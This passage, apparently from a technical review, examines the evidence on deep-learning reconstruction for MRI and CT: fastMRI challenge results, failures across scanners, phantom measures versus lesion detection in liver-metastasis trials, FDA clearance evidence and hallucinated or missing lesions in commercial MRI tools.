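The second challenge moved to brain scans, 6,970 from Siemens scanners and 329 from GE and Philips scanners. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report 19 entries from eight groups. Two tracks used Siemens scans, one at R = 4 and the other at R = 8. The third, the transfer track, used GE and Philips scans at R = 4, but teams could train their networks only on the Siemens data.

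SSIM again determined the three finalists in each track. A neuroradiologist then chose six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. Six other radiologists ranked the finalists by how well they showed the abnormality compared with the complete scan, rather than by general image quality. In the table, a rank of 1 is best.

| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Average rank from radiologists |
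|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, R = 4 | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| Siemens, R = 4 | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| Siemens, R = 4 | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| Siemens, R = 8 | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| Siemens, R = 8 | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| Siemens, R = 8 | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer, R = 4 | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer, R = 4 | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer, R = 4 | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

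AIRS Medical won every track on both measures. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best rank from the radiologists. The two measures gave different second and third places on the Siemens scans, where the SSIM scores differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. The radiologists also agreed with one another more when the SSIM scores were further apart. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.46 at R = 4, 0.39 at R = 8 and 0.78 in the transfer track.

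SSIM was therefore a fair guide to large differences between methods on the same scans. It was much less useful for comparing contrasts, the image types produced by setting an MRI scanner to emphasise different tissue properties. Among the R = 4 images from AIRS Medical, SSIM was highest for T1 images taken after an injection of contrast agent (0.969) and lowest for FLAIR images, which suppress the signal from fluid (0.930). Yet the radiologists found artefacts more troublesome in the post-injection images.

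A high score also did not mean that an image was usable. The winning R = 8 brain entry had a higher average SSIM than any R = 4 knee entry from the year before, but several radiologists said none of the R = 8 brain images would be acceptable.

The empty air around the head also affected the scores, because the reference images contain noise there. This background has no medical importance, but a team called HungryGrads lost about 0.3 in SSIM by setting it to almost zero. When the organisers later recalculated the scores without most of the background, HungryGrads still missed the finals, but ATB would have qualified for the transfer final. In 2019, one team had trained a separate network to put the noise back.

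### Structures the finalists lost or invented

Both groups of organisers published examples of medically important errors. In one knee from 2019, the complete scan showed a small osteophyte (a bony outgrowth) beneath the cartilage, but none of the four finalists' reconstructions showed it at R = 4. At R = 8, none clearly showed a torn meniscus in another knee. However, all four handled the distortion around a metal implant, although many people had feared networks would behave unpredictably on such unusual scans.

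Knoll and colleagues point out that any method might have lost the osteophyte at R = 4. The radiologists saw no compressed-sensing images, so the challenge cannot show whether this is true. Darestani and colleagues compared four methods on 22 knees and found compressed sensing the least accurate in the abnormal regions, which makes the suggestion plausible.

The 2020 entries also contained invented structures. At R = 4, Neurospin's network added a false blood vessel to one brain, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. At R = 8, ATB's network drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid and blurred the edge of a mass. ResoNNance's network added what looked like a fold of the brain or a large vessel. In other images, a network made an abnormality look like normal anatomy.

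These images had high SSIM scores. The errors occurred without the harmful perturbations that researchers search for in adversarial tests, so networks can hallucinate on ordinary patient data. Muckley and colleagues published selected examples and had no automatic way to find others, so the challenge gives no estimate of how often hallucinations occur.

### What the radiologists did not test

The radiologists had the complete scan next to each reconstruction. This helped them notice a missing tear, but a doctor who sees only the accelerated image has no such help. The radiologists also did not make diagnoses from the reconstructions, so the rankings do not show how many patients would have received a different diagnosis. Both challenges had only five or six cases per track, too few to learn much about rare diseases.

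Both challenges also used retrospective subsampling. In 2020, the organisers slightly adjusted the spacing of the k-space lines to reach exactly R = 4 or R = 8. A real scanner spaces the lines evenly and also records the centre in full, which gives a slightly lower R. Because of this difference, participants expected their networks to need further training before clinical use. Muckley and colleagues recommend testing the methods on scans that are actually accelerated before hospitals adopt them.

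### Scans from GE and Philips

Many networks in the transfer track failed on GE scans because of how the scanner saved its data. MRI scanners usually take extra samples along one direction of k-space (frequency oversampling). Siemens and Philips scanners keep these samples in the raw file, but the GE scanner removed them automatically. A network trained on Siemens files could lose 0.1 to 0.4 in SSIM if its developers did not adjust for the difference.

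Reconstructions from the Philips files had fewer problems than those from the GE files. ResoNNance's reconstructions, for example, had obvious artefacts on GE scans but fewer on a Philips scan. The radiologists gave ResoNNance's transfer images an average artefact score of 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 means that a problem would affect diagnosis. The GE scanner also used a different kind of FLAIR, based on T1 contrast instead of T2.

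A developer who knows about a difference in file format can correct for it, so this failure is less worrying than a failure to handle unfamiliar anatomy. But the teams did not learn that the track would include GE and Philips data until the two-week submission period began. A hospital could face a similar surprise after a software update.

The winner, AIRS Medical, did worst on T1 images without contrast agent, which its average score did not show. It scored 0.902 on these images, below MRRecon at 0.946 and ResoNNance at 0.936. The radiologists never saw images of this type because the neuroradiologist had chosen only post-injection T1, T2 and FLAIR cases.

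The track also had no comparison network trained on GE or Philips data, so it is hard to tell how much the change of scanner reduced accuracy. On T2 images, AIRS Medical scored higher in the transfer track (0.975) than on Siemens scans at the same R (0.965). The unfamiliar scans may have been easier to reconstruct.

The same problem was clearer in another competition. *Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction Challenge* (2022) reports that networks scored higher on brain scans from an unfamiliar 32-channel coil than on familiar data, although the images looked worse. The networks also had difficulty with fine details such as lacunes, which are small cavities in the brain. A higher score on new data is therefore weak evidence that a network has adapted to it.

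### Controlled changes of noise, contrast and anatomy

Changing scanners alters several things at once, and a controlled study can separate some of them. Knoll, Hammernik and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the generalization of learned image reconstruction*, trained networks on data that differed in noise, contrast and sampling pattern, then tested them on ten knee scans from patients. They also trained on synthetic data made from a public image collection. According to Noordman and colleagues, a mismatch in the signal-to-noise ratio had the largest effect. Such mismatches can occur even within one hospital. In fastMRI, the ratio differs by a factor of about four between knee scans that suppress the signal from fat and those that do not.

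Johnson, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Robustness of Learned MR Image Reconstruction to Systematic Deviations*, retested the 2019 challenge entries on altered data. The changes included small differences in anatomy, added k-space noise and a different number of coils. All the methods performed very similarly, despite differences in their design and training, but the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* describes many of them as sensitive to the changes. All the teams had trained on fastMRI, so the similarity may be because the shared data mattered more than the design.

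Compressed sensing, which uses no training data, did not cope better than trained methods when Darestani and colleagues switched to a second collection of knee scans. But the new slices, from Stanford, were noisier because they were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm, so some of the loss in SSIM may be due to scans that were harder for any method to reconstruct.

Their test with a change of anatomy avoids this problem because it uses the same test images for both versions of a method. They trained the U-Net and VarNet on knee images, tested them on 100 brain images, and compared the results with those of the same networks trained on brain images. They also did the reverse. For compressed sensing and the untrained ConvDecoder, they changed only the images used to tune the settings. The drop in SSIM was again similar for all four methods.

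However, similar losses in SSIM can come from different kinds of error. After the change of anatomy, the trained networks left aliasing artefacts in some images, while ConvDecoder was more stable. Compressed sensing produced such artefacts whether or not the anatomy had changed.

In a third test, Darestani and colleagues looked for images that were inherently hard to reconstruct. They reconstructed 995 knee slices with a fifth method, a network from the 2019 challenge, and kept the 100 with the lowest SSIM. All four original methods did worse on these slices, by similar amounts. The difficult slices had more of their signal away from the centre of k-space, where an accelerated scan skips most of the samples. A few also had noisy reference images.

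The methods mostly kept their ranking in all three tests, so methods that scored better on familiar data usually scored better on unfamiliar data too. But the researchers had to correct one mismatch by hand. The Stanford k-space grids were smaller than those in fastMRI, and VarNet did particularly badly until they enlarged the grids. The GE files in the transfer track had a similar problem.

### Training on more varied scans

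If the training data matter more than the design, adding other kinds of scan should help. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained three types of network on 13 datasets totaling 413,000 slices, from scanners made by four manufacturers and with very different magnet strengths. They then tested the networks at R = 4 on four datasets left out of training.

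The table gives Lin and Heckel's results for VarNet in LPIPS, a score that compares two images using the internal features of a pretrained network. Lower scores are better, and they cite evidence that LPIPS agrees with radiologists' ratings better than SSIM does. The last column is for a network trained on the same kind of data as the test images.

| Test data | Trained on fastMRI knees | Trained on fastMRI brains | Trained on 13 datasets | Trained on matching data |
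|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359, brains seen from the side | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| NYU, knees | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| M4Raw GRE, brains in a weak magnet | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 |

The network trained on 13 datasets did best among the three that had not trained on matching data. It also performed about as well on fastMRI as the networks trained only on fastMRI knees or brains.

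The largest improvement, on CC-359, is less impressive than it looks because the network had already trained on data from that scanner, and probably on some of the same heads. The 13 training datasets included views of the brain from above and from the front, taken from the same collection of 67 three-dimensional scans. On M4Raw, the improvement over the network trained on fastMRI brains was tiny, although the training data included other contrasts from M4Raw.

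The Stanford 2D result is better evidence because the training data did not include that collection in any form. But the matching network trained on only about 2,000 slices, so a larger matching dataset might have revealed a wider gap. Lin and Heckel acknowledge that training on varied data often fails to close the gap completely.

They also corrected for differences in image size and matched each output's brightness and contrast to the reference before scoring it. The brightness correction is reasonable because radiologists routinely adjust brightness themselves. But the results apply only if someone has already handled the kind of format problem that caused failures in the transfer track.

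Training at several acceleration factors (R) also helped. Lin and Heckel trained U-Nets on knee scans at a single value of R and then tested them at R = 3. The network trained at R = 8 had an SSIM of 0.867 at that setting but only 0.834 at R = 3, even though it received more than twice as many measurements. Antun and colleagues had found the same fault in three of their networks. A U-Net trained at R = 2, 4, 8 and 16 together reached 0.912 at R = 3, close to the 0.921 of a network trained for that setting. At the four values used in training, it scored within 0.001 of the networks trained at those values alone.

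Another experiment tested whether a network trained on healthy people will erase signs of disease from images. Lin and Heckel trained one set of networks on about 4,500 fastMRI brain images from scans that radiologists had labelled normal for the patient's age. They trained a second set on the same images plus 2,500 that showed abnormalities. For small abnormalities (at most 1 per cent of the image), the VarNets from both sets had an average SSIM of about 0.948 inside the abnormal region.

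Lin and Heckel suggest that networks learn small local patterns, and that abnormalities are made of patterns that also occur in healthy tissue. This is reassuring for abnormalities common enough to appear in fastMRI, but less so for rare ones. In the most difficult cases, the two VarNets sometimes gave noticeably different results.

Çukur and colleagues still listed weak performance across scanners and anatomies as an active research topic in 2025. The MosaicMRI experiments of 2026 confirm that fastMRI alone is too narrow a training set for joint and spine scans. But they compared two separate training sets and did not test whether combining the two would work as well as matching data.

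Longer training can also worsen results on unfamiliar scans. When Lin and Heckel trained a U-Net on one type of brain scan, its results on knees improved for the first 15 passes through the data and then got worse, while its results on brains kept improving slightly. The extra training would therefore raise scores on a leaderboard that uses only familiar scans. The two best teams in the 2020 transfer track trained for the fewest passes of the five finalists. AIRS Medical used 20 and MRRecon fewer than 5, while the others used 50 to 100. The teams' designs differed in many other ways, so this may be a coincidence.

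Stopping training early reduces accuracy on familiar scans only slightly, but adapting a network to one new scanner has a larger drawback. When Lin and Heckel gave their broadly trained networks further training on one of the four left-out datasets, results improved on that dataset but worsened on the others. A hospital that adapts a network to its own scanner would need to test the network again after buying a different scanner.

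## CT phantom measurements compared with lesion detection in patients

The radiologists in the MRI challenges compared images side by side. Researchers testing commercial CT software have also counted how many known tumours radiologists can find in the images it reconstructs. At reduced radiation doses, these images often looked better than conventional ones, but radiologists found fewer small tumours in them.

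These products are mainly meant to remove noise from low-dose scans, which still cover all the usual angles. Canon Medical (2025) describes its AiCE software, launched in 2018, as the first commercial deep-learning reconstruction. GE's TrueFidelity received approval in 2019, and Philips sells a similar product called Precise Image.

Deep-learning reconstruction products compete with two older methods. Filtered back-projection is fast but noisy at low doses. Iterative reconstruction suppresses the noise, but radiologists have called the results "blotchy" or "plastic". According to *First Results of a New Deep Learning Reconstruction Algorithm on Image Quality*, Canon trained AiCE to reproduce high-quality iterative images, while GE trained TrueFidelity on high-quality filtered back-projections of patients and phantoms. In *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT*, a review by employees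 of a rival manufacturer, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain that TrueFidelity processes the X-ray readings, whereas AiCE cleans up an image that another method has already reconstructed. Because of these differences, results for one product may not apply to another.

### What a phantom test measures

The simplest measurement is noise, the standard deviation of the pixel values in a uniform part of the phantom. CT pixel values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000.

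The noise power spectrum (NPS) describes noise texture by giving the strength of the noise at each spatial frequency. Two images can have the same noise standard deviation even if one has fine grain and the other has blotches the size of a small tumour.

To measure resolution, testers scan a thin wire and calculate how much contrast the image keeps at each spatial frequency. Some reconstruction methods blur faint objects more than bright ones, so testers may repeat the measurement with a disc of a chosen contrast, which gives the task transfer function (TTF).

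The detectability index, d′, combines these measurements to estimate how easily a simple mathematical observer could tell an image containing a known disc from one without it. A common version is

d′² = [∬ |W|² TTF² du dv]² / ∬ |W|² TTF² NPS du dv

where u and v are spatial frequencies and W is the Fourier transform of the disc. The top of the fraction depends on how much of the disc's signal survives reconstruction, and the bottom on how much noise lies at the same frequencies.

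With filtered back-projection, the NPS is inversely proportional to the dose, so d′ grows with the square root of the dose. If a new method halves the noise without changing its texture or the resolution, the NPS falls to a quarter and d′ doubles, as they would if the dose were quadrupled. If d′ also grows with the square root of the dose for the new method, a manufacturer can claim a 75 per cent dose reduction. Canon Medical has used an observer of this type to set maximum dose-reduction figures for one of its scanners.

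### Why these measurements can mislead

The calculation works for filtered back-projection because that method is linear. Reconstructing a lesion plus noise gives the same image as reconstructing each alone and adding the two images, so engineers can measure noise and resolution separately and combine the results. Iterative methods and neural networks are not linear, and how they treat an object depends on what else is in the image.

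For example, software could erase any difference below 10 HU between a pixel and its surroundings and leave larger differences alone. In a uniform phantom where the noise has a standard deviation of 2 HU, it would remove practically all the noise. A metal wire, hundreds of HU brighter than its surroundings, would stay sharp. The d′ calculated from these two results would be very high. But if the phantom contained a disc 6 HU darker than its surroundings, the software would erase about 98 per cent of the disc's pixels, even though the disc was clearly visible in the original noisy image.

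Measuring the TTF with an equally faint disc would expose this fault. But a network's output may also depend on an object's size, shape and surroundings, and a phantom can include only a few combinations of these. *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) cites phantom studies in which TrueFidelity reduced noise without changing the noise texture but somewhat degraded resolution at low contrast.

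Uniform plastic is also easy to denoise. The correct image is a single flat value, so even very heavy averaging improves the result. In a liver, the same averaging could remove a small vessel or metastasis. TrueFidelity may have a further advantage on phantom tests because its training data included phantoms. Ell 50, the CT network trained only on simulated ellipses, erased every inserted symbol, so training on simple shapes does not guarantee that a network will preserve other details.

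More realistic phantoms reduce this problem. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* used phantoms that imitate a patient's anatomy. Readers detected 1 cm lesions better with deep-learning reconstruction than with either older method. But the researchers used the same anatomical background throughout and warn that another background or lesion size might change the results. Researchers still use phantom results to inform proposals for patients. In July 2026, Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues used an abdominal phantom in *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT* to assess whether hospitals could inject less contrast agent.

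### Liver metastases at a third of the dose

Liver metastases are hard to detect on CT because they are often small and only slightly darker than the surrounding tissue. In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (2022), Jensen, Gupta and colleagues scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had a standard-dose scan and a reduced-dose scan in one breath hold. The average dose fell by 65 per cent, from 34.9 to 12.2 milligray (mGy). They reconstructed the standard-dose scans with filtered back-projection and the reduced-dose scans with deep learning.

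Three radiologists searched the images for 161 lesions, 127 of them metastases. They found 63 of the 65 lesions of 0.5 cm or less on the standard scans and 47 on the reduced-dose scans. The researchers found no difference in detection for larger lesions. The radiologists also classified fewer lesions correctly at the reduced dose (67.1 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent at the standard dose) and were less confident.

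Yet the same radiologists rated the image quality of the reduced-dose scans higher. The metastases also had a higher contrast-to-noise ratio (the difference in brightness between lesion and liver, divided by the noise) on those scans, at 3.9 compared with 3.5. Both common measures of quality were therefore better for the scans on which radiologists missed more small lesions. Radiology Business reported the study under the headline *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%*, but also quoted Jensen's warning about small, faint lesions.

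The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so it cannot show which caused the misses. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers suggests that the dose mattered. In *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019) found worse detection at a reduced dose with filtered back-projection and iterative reconstruction.

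### The same software on a phantom and in patients

A research group in Oslo tested TrueFidelity first on a phantom and then in patients. Both studies used a GE Revolution scanner, the software's high-strength setting and the same iterative method for comparison.

For the phantom study, Njølstad and colleagues placed four inserts containing faint lesions of 4 to 8 mm in a model of the upper abdomen. Twenty readers, half of them radiologists, saw pairs of images and chose the one more likely to contain lesions. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. Scores were 9.8 percentage points higher with TrueFidelity than with iterative reconstruction at 10 mGy, and 5.2 points higher at 5 mGy. The difference was not statistically significant at 20 or 25 mGy. The researchers fitted curves to the scores and estimated that TrueFidelity could match iterative reconstruction with 42 per cent less radiation.

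In the later study, *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) scanned 44 patients with liver metastases at three doses, averaging 14.2, 7.8 and 5.1 mGy, and reconstructed every scan both ways. Two radiologists searched the images without knowing the dose or method. A third decided which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and each patient's earlier and later imaging. The table shows how many lesions at least one of the first two radiologists found.

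| | Standard dose, iterative | Standard dose, TrueFidelity | Medium dose, iterative | Medium dose, TrueFidelity | Low dose, iterative | Low dose, TrueFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the liver (HU) | 11.2 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| 115 lesions over 10 mm | 104 | 105 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 169 lesions over 5 and up to 10 mm | 142 | 142 | 98 | 99 | 81 | 89 |
| 64 lesions up to 5 mm | 43 | 42 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 16 |
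| All 348 lesions | 289 | 289 | 222 | 227 | 201 | 205 |
| False positives | 25 | 21 | 15 | 18 | 24 | 20 |

TrueFidelity reduced noise by about 40 per cent on average, but at each dose the readers found nearly the same number of lesions with it as with iterative reconstruction. Its low-dose images were less noisy than the standard-dose iterative images, yet the readers found 84 fewer lesions in them.

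Based on the phantom estimate, TrueFidelity should match standard-dose iterative reconstruction at about 8.2 mGy, 42 per cent below the standard 14.2 mGy. The medium dose was close to this, but the readers found 227 lesions with it, compared with 289 at the standard dose. The lower dose may not explain the whole gap. The reduced-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the liver was about 6 HU darker because some of the contrast agent had washed out. The third radiologist also identified the real lesions partly from the standard-dose scans, which could have favoured that dose.

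Neither problem affects comparisons at a single dose. In patients, TrueFidelity improved detection by only 1.4 percentage points at the medium dose and 1.1 points at the low dose, and neither difference was significant. These figures are not on the same scale as the phantom scores, but the clear advantage on the phantom had almost disappeared. One likely reason is that the phantom readers knew one image in each pair contained lesions, while the radiologists reading patient scans had to search a whole liver and distinguish lesions from vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat.

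The two patient studies also show that a percentage dose reduction is hard to interpret without the starting dose. The reduced dose in the 2022 trial, 12.2 mGy, was close to the standard dose in Oslo. Detection rates for lesions up to 5 mm at these doses were also similar, at 72 per cent in the 2022 trial and 66 per cent with TrueFidelity in Oslo.

### Studies in which detection held up

Other studies are more favourable to deep learning, especially when the dose stays the same. *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023) compared TrueFidelity at medium strength with iterative reconstruction at a standard dose of 24.1 mGy. Njølstad and colleagues report that its readers detected 32 of 33 lesions up to 5 mm with deep learning and 26 with the iterative method. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) also reported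 a benefit. A retrospective study by Cao and colleagues found no difference, but it included only 25 lesions of 10 mm or less. The Oslo study had many more small lesions, and the two methods performed equally well in it at equal doses.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT* describes a prospective study of 80 people that supported reducing the radiation dose by up to 45 per cent. The study combined deep learning with dual-energy CT, which uses two X-ray energies and can make the contrast agent stand out more, so the network may not account for the whole reduction. Other evidence suggests that lesion detection can be maintained at about half the usual dose, but that small metastases are harder to detect at larger reductions. The Oslo results at the medium dose are less encouraging. Overall, the evidence supports some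 dose reduction when doctors are looking for larger lesions, but it does not establish a safe percentage for small ones.

### Lost dose, over-smoothing and hallucination

A radiologist may miss a small lesion because the scanner recorded too little information about it, the software blurred it, or the software hallucinated, meaning it replaced the lesion with realistic but false anatomy.

Suppose that, at the scale of a small lesion, the contrast with the liver is 15 HU and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 HU. The contrast is then three times the noise. At 36 per cent of the dose, the noise rises to 5/√0.36, or about 8.3 HU, and the ratio falls to 1.8. A linear filter can bring the noise back to 5 HU, but it also reduces the contrast to 9 HU, so the ratio is still 1.8. The image looks cleaner, but the lesion is no easier to detect. A network can do better only by using what it has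 learned about other livers, which may be wrong for this patient.

The Oslo results suggest that the lower dose caused most of the missed lesions. From the standard to the low dose, the number of detected lesions fell by 88 with iterative reconstruction and by 84 with TrueFidelity. If the network had caused most of the misses, the drop with TrueFidelity should have been much larger.

There is weaker evidence of over-smoothing. Among lesions up to 5 mm, TrueFidelity detected one fewer at the standard dose, three fewer at the medium dose and five fewer at the low dose. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they fit over-smoothing, which should affect the smallest lesions first. Njølstad and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which some readers noticed slight blurring of lesions under 5 mm at higher strengths.

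Across the three doses, TrueFidelity had 59 false positives and iterative reconstruction had 64. If TrueFidelity often invented lesions, it should have had more. The third radiologist attributed false positives to causes such as vessels and variations in blood flow. This is reassuring, but the study included only 44 patients. It also counted only suspected liver lesions, so it would have missed an invented structure elsewhere, or one that the readers ignored.

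A subtler error could change a real lesion's appearance. At the standard dose, at least one reader correctly judged 17 of the 51 benign lesions to be benign with iterative reconstruction, but only 9 with TrueFidelity. The gap was only one or two lesions at the lower doses, so the larger gap at the standard dose may be due to chance.

CT networks can hallucinate. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that received an image with a quarter of the original resolution and added two loops of bowel and plaque-like features. These would be hard to recognise as false without the reference image. But sharpening such a coarse image is a different task from removing noise from a complete scan, so the example is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would add false features. Researchers have also tried automatic hallucination detectors on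 CT.

Granstedt and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary over-smoothing, which a radiologist may notice and switch off. The distinction is less clear when the smoothed image has a natural texture. A radiologist can tell from the plastic look of iterative reconstruction that the software has smoothed the image heavily, but GE designed TrueFidelity to imitate the texture of filtered back-projection. If TrueFidelity removed a lesion and left normal-looking liver in its place, the result would be a hallucination.

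When a lesion is missed, a hospital could reconstruct the same X-ray readings by filtered back-projection. If the lesion is clear in that image, the learned method has removed or obscured it. If it isn't, the reduced dose is the more likely explanation, although the noise may still hide a faint trace of the lesion.

### What the FDA accepts as evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared TrueFidelity and AiCE in 2019 through its 510(k) procedure, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The public summaries describe the evidence but may omit details that the FDA's reviewers saw.

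GE's summary, which the regulatory website Innolitics republished as *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* (2019), lists phantom tests of noise, texture, resolution, low-contrast detectability and artefacts. GE reconstructed the same raw data with TrueFidelity and with its older iterative method, ASiR-V, so the dose was identical. It also used 60 existing patient scans. Three of nine radiologists read each case, rated diagnostic image quality on a five-point scale and compared the texture and sharpness of the two versions. One radiologist then checked faint and small lesions in the abdomen and pelvis and confirmed that the images were of diagnostic quality. The summary does not report how many lesions were found or missed.

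The clearance evidence supports the fairly modest claim that TrueFidelity performs as well as ASiR-V at the same dose. The Oslo study, which also used ASiR-V for comparison, found much the same for liver lesions. The clearance evidence does not show that a hospital can lower the dose and still find the same lesions.

Canon's clearance included a much stronger claim about dose, a reduction of 79.6 to 82.4 per cent compared with filtered back-projection (Innolitics, *Aquilion ONE (TSX-305A/6) V8.9 with AiCE*, 2019). The figure comes from a mathematical observer, not from radiologists looking for disease. The evidence from patients was one radiologist's judgement that representative images of the abdomen and pelvis, lungs and heart were of diagnostic quality. The Oslo study tested GE's software, so it does not directly contradict Canon's figure, but it shows that phantom estimates can carry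 over poorly to patients.

Later clearances followed a similar pattern. For an update to TrueFidelity, Innolitics (2022) describes image-quality ratings by six radiologists on 40 cases. A year later, GE extended the updated software to several other scanner models. For this extension, FDA (2023) reports only bench tests, including tests with a phantom representing a child, and no new reader study. GE argued that the algorithm was unchanged. That is reasonable for a small hardware change, but the MRI challenges showed that a network can fail on another scanner for reasons as simple as a different file format.

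The evidence for another product, Deep Recon, did include a comparison between doses. According to Innolitics, readers rated 20 low-dose scans reconstructed with the software as equivalent to or better than 20 standard-dose scans made by filtered back-projection. But the readers were again rating image quality, and in the 2022 metastasis trial, readers found fewer small lesions in the higher-rated images.

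The most recent example is SubtleHD-CT, a program that enhances finished CT images from any manufacturer's scanner. Its developer, Subtle Medical, states in FDA (2026) that the quantitative validation was "conducted exclusively using phantom data". The tests used simulated round lesions, mostly 3 to 10 mm across, and measured the NPS, TTF and d′. A separate reader study assessed image quality on varied patient scans. According to the document, the quantitative results apply only to images taken at standard or higher doses and reconstructed with filtered back-projection, and the program has "unknown performance" on images from iterative or deep-learning methods. The document tells radiologists to use the enhanced image alongside the original, which gives them a chance to notice a lesion that the software has removed.

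In these clearances, the numerical claims about detectability and dose are based on phantom measurements, while the evidence from patients consists of opinions about image quality. Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA recommend more demanding tests for hallucinations, with tasks such as detecting and classifying disease in patient images whose disease labels come from follow-up. They also warn that a network could make fewer serious errors than an older method and still harm more patients, because its errors are harder to recognise.

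## What hospital studies of commercial MRI reconstruction found

Commercial MRI software is designed to shorten scans, whereas the CT products are designed to lower the radiation dose. A quick scan produces a noisy or coarse image, and a neural network is meant to restore the quality. Scanner manufacturers usually build the network into the scanner, where it works on k-space data. Other companies sell programs that enhance finished images from any scanner. Most products make scans two to four times faster.

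In 2025, seven physicians surveyed the evidence for tools certified in the United States or Europe. They asked the companies for every peer-reviewed study of their products and compiled 93 studies covering 12,177 patients. Readers judged image quality by eye in 94 per cent of the studies, and 90 per cent measured signal or contrast against noise in a large region of the image. Far fewer studies clearly included an analysis of small lesions.

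| Analysis of small lesions | Scanner manufacturers' tools (82 studies) | Independent tools (11 studies) | All (93 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 22% | 82% | 29% |
| No | 34% | 9% | 31% |
| Unclear | 44% | 9% | 40% |

Most of the studies assessed diagnostic performance in some form, which tests lesion detection indirectly. But small lesions are the hardest to detect, and the CT trial of liver metastases showed that rating image quality is a poor substitute for testing whether readers find them. The companies also supplied the studies, so unfavourable results may be missing. Two of the seven physicians have industry ties. One runs the company AI Medical, and the other holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells an MRI enhancement program.

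An example in the survey shows why noise measurements can't replace a search for lesions. An experimental program sharpened a brain scan from an old, weak scanner and improved the contrast between grey and white matter. It also added a false lesion in the left frontal lobe, enlarged one fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and erased a smaller one beside it. Noise measured in a large, uniform region might still have fallen. The program was a research tool working under extreme conditions, but most studies of commercial products relied on this kind of noise measurement.

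### Lesions that faded or disappeared

The survey's most worrying case is a patient with several tiny spots in the brain that were probably metastases. The spots were visible on a standard scan with contrast agent, absent from a follow-up scan made with a commercial acceleration method, and visible again on a later standard scan. The physicians checked that small differences in slice position did not explain the change. Without the third scan, a doctor might have concluded that the metastases had gone.

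Either the faster scan or the network could have hidden the spots, as with the lesions missed in CT. The published images do not include a reconstruction without the network, which might have shown the cause.

In another patient, a standard FLAIR scan lasting 3 minutes 38 seconds showed several small bright lesions in the white matter. On a 45-second scan reconstructed with a commercial tool, the lesions were fainter, and a radiologist could have missed them. The shorter scan was about five times faster than the standard one, a speedup beyond the usual range.

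A third example is a study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers missed five on the accelerated images. The survey gives the sensitivity as 92 per cent, but 89 of 94 is 95 per cent, so the two figures may come from different counts. Readers were more likely to miss lesions under 4 mm that took up little contrast agent. The study used an unusual protocol that reduced resolution in a direction where this saves no time, so readers might have missed fewer lesions with a better protocol. Radiation oncologists who outlined the tumours for treatment drew similar volumes on both kinds of image.

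Missing a metastasis is more likely to affect a patient's treatment when it is the only one than when there are many. In multiple sclerosis, likewise, a single new lesion can affect the choice of drug. Still, standard scans miss lesions too. A double dose of contrast agent, a stronger magnet or a longer scan can reveal more, but hospitals already accept missing some lesions in exchange for faster scans.

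The survey team argues that serious losses mostly occur at extreme acceleration. It reproduces a series of brain images in which abnormalities faded as R rose, with most of the losses above R = 24. At accelerations of up to R = 100, even large tumours disappeared. The series is reassuring about large lesions, but less so about small ones. In the fastMRI challenges, all four finalists lost a small bony outgrowth at R = 4, and one network added a blood vessel that was not there at the same setting. Those were research networks, so their errors do not show how a commercial product would perform, but they do show that a low R does not guarantee an accurate image.

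### New artefacts and invented lesions

The survey team judges that hallucinations are probably rare at the settings recommended for hospitals. Iagaru and colleagues, however, write that hallucinations in MRI "are not rare events". They base this on a study by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2025), *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, which compared standard scans with accelerated scans reconstructed by a Siemens product.

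Its findings, as Iagaru and colleagues quote them, were mixed. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and it matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7 per cent of sequences. A sequence is one series of images within an examination, with its own scanner settings. But the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly defined. Existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8 per cent.

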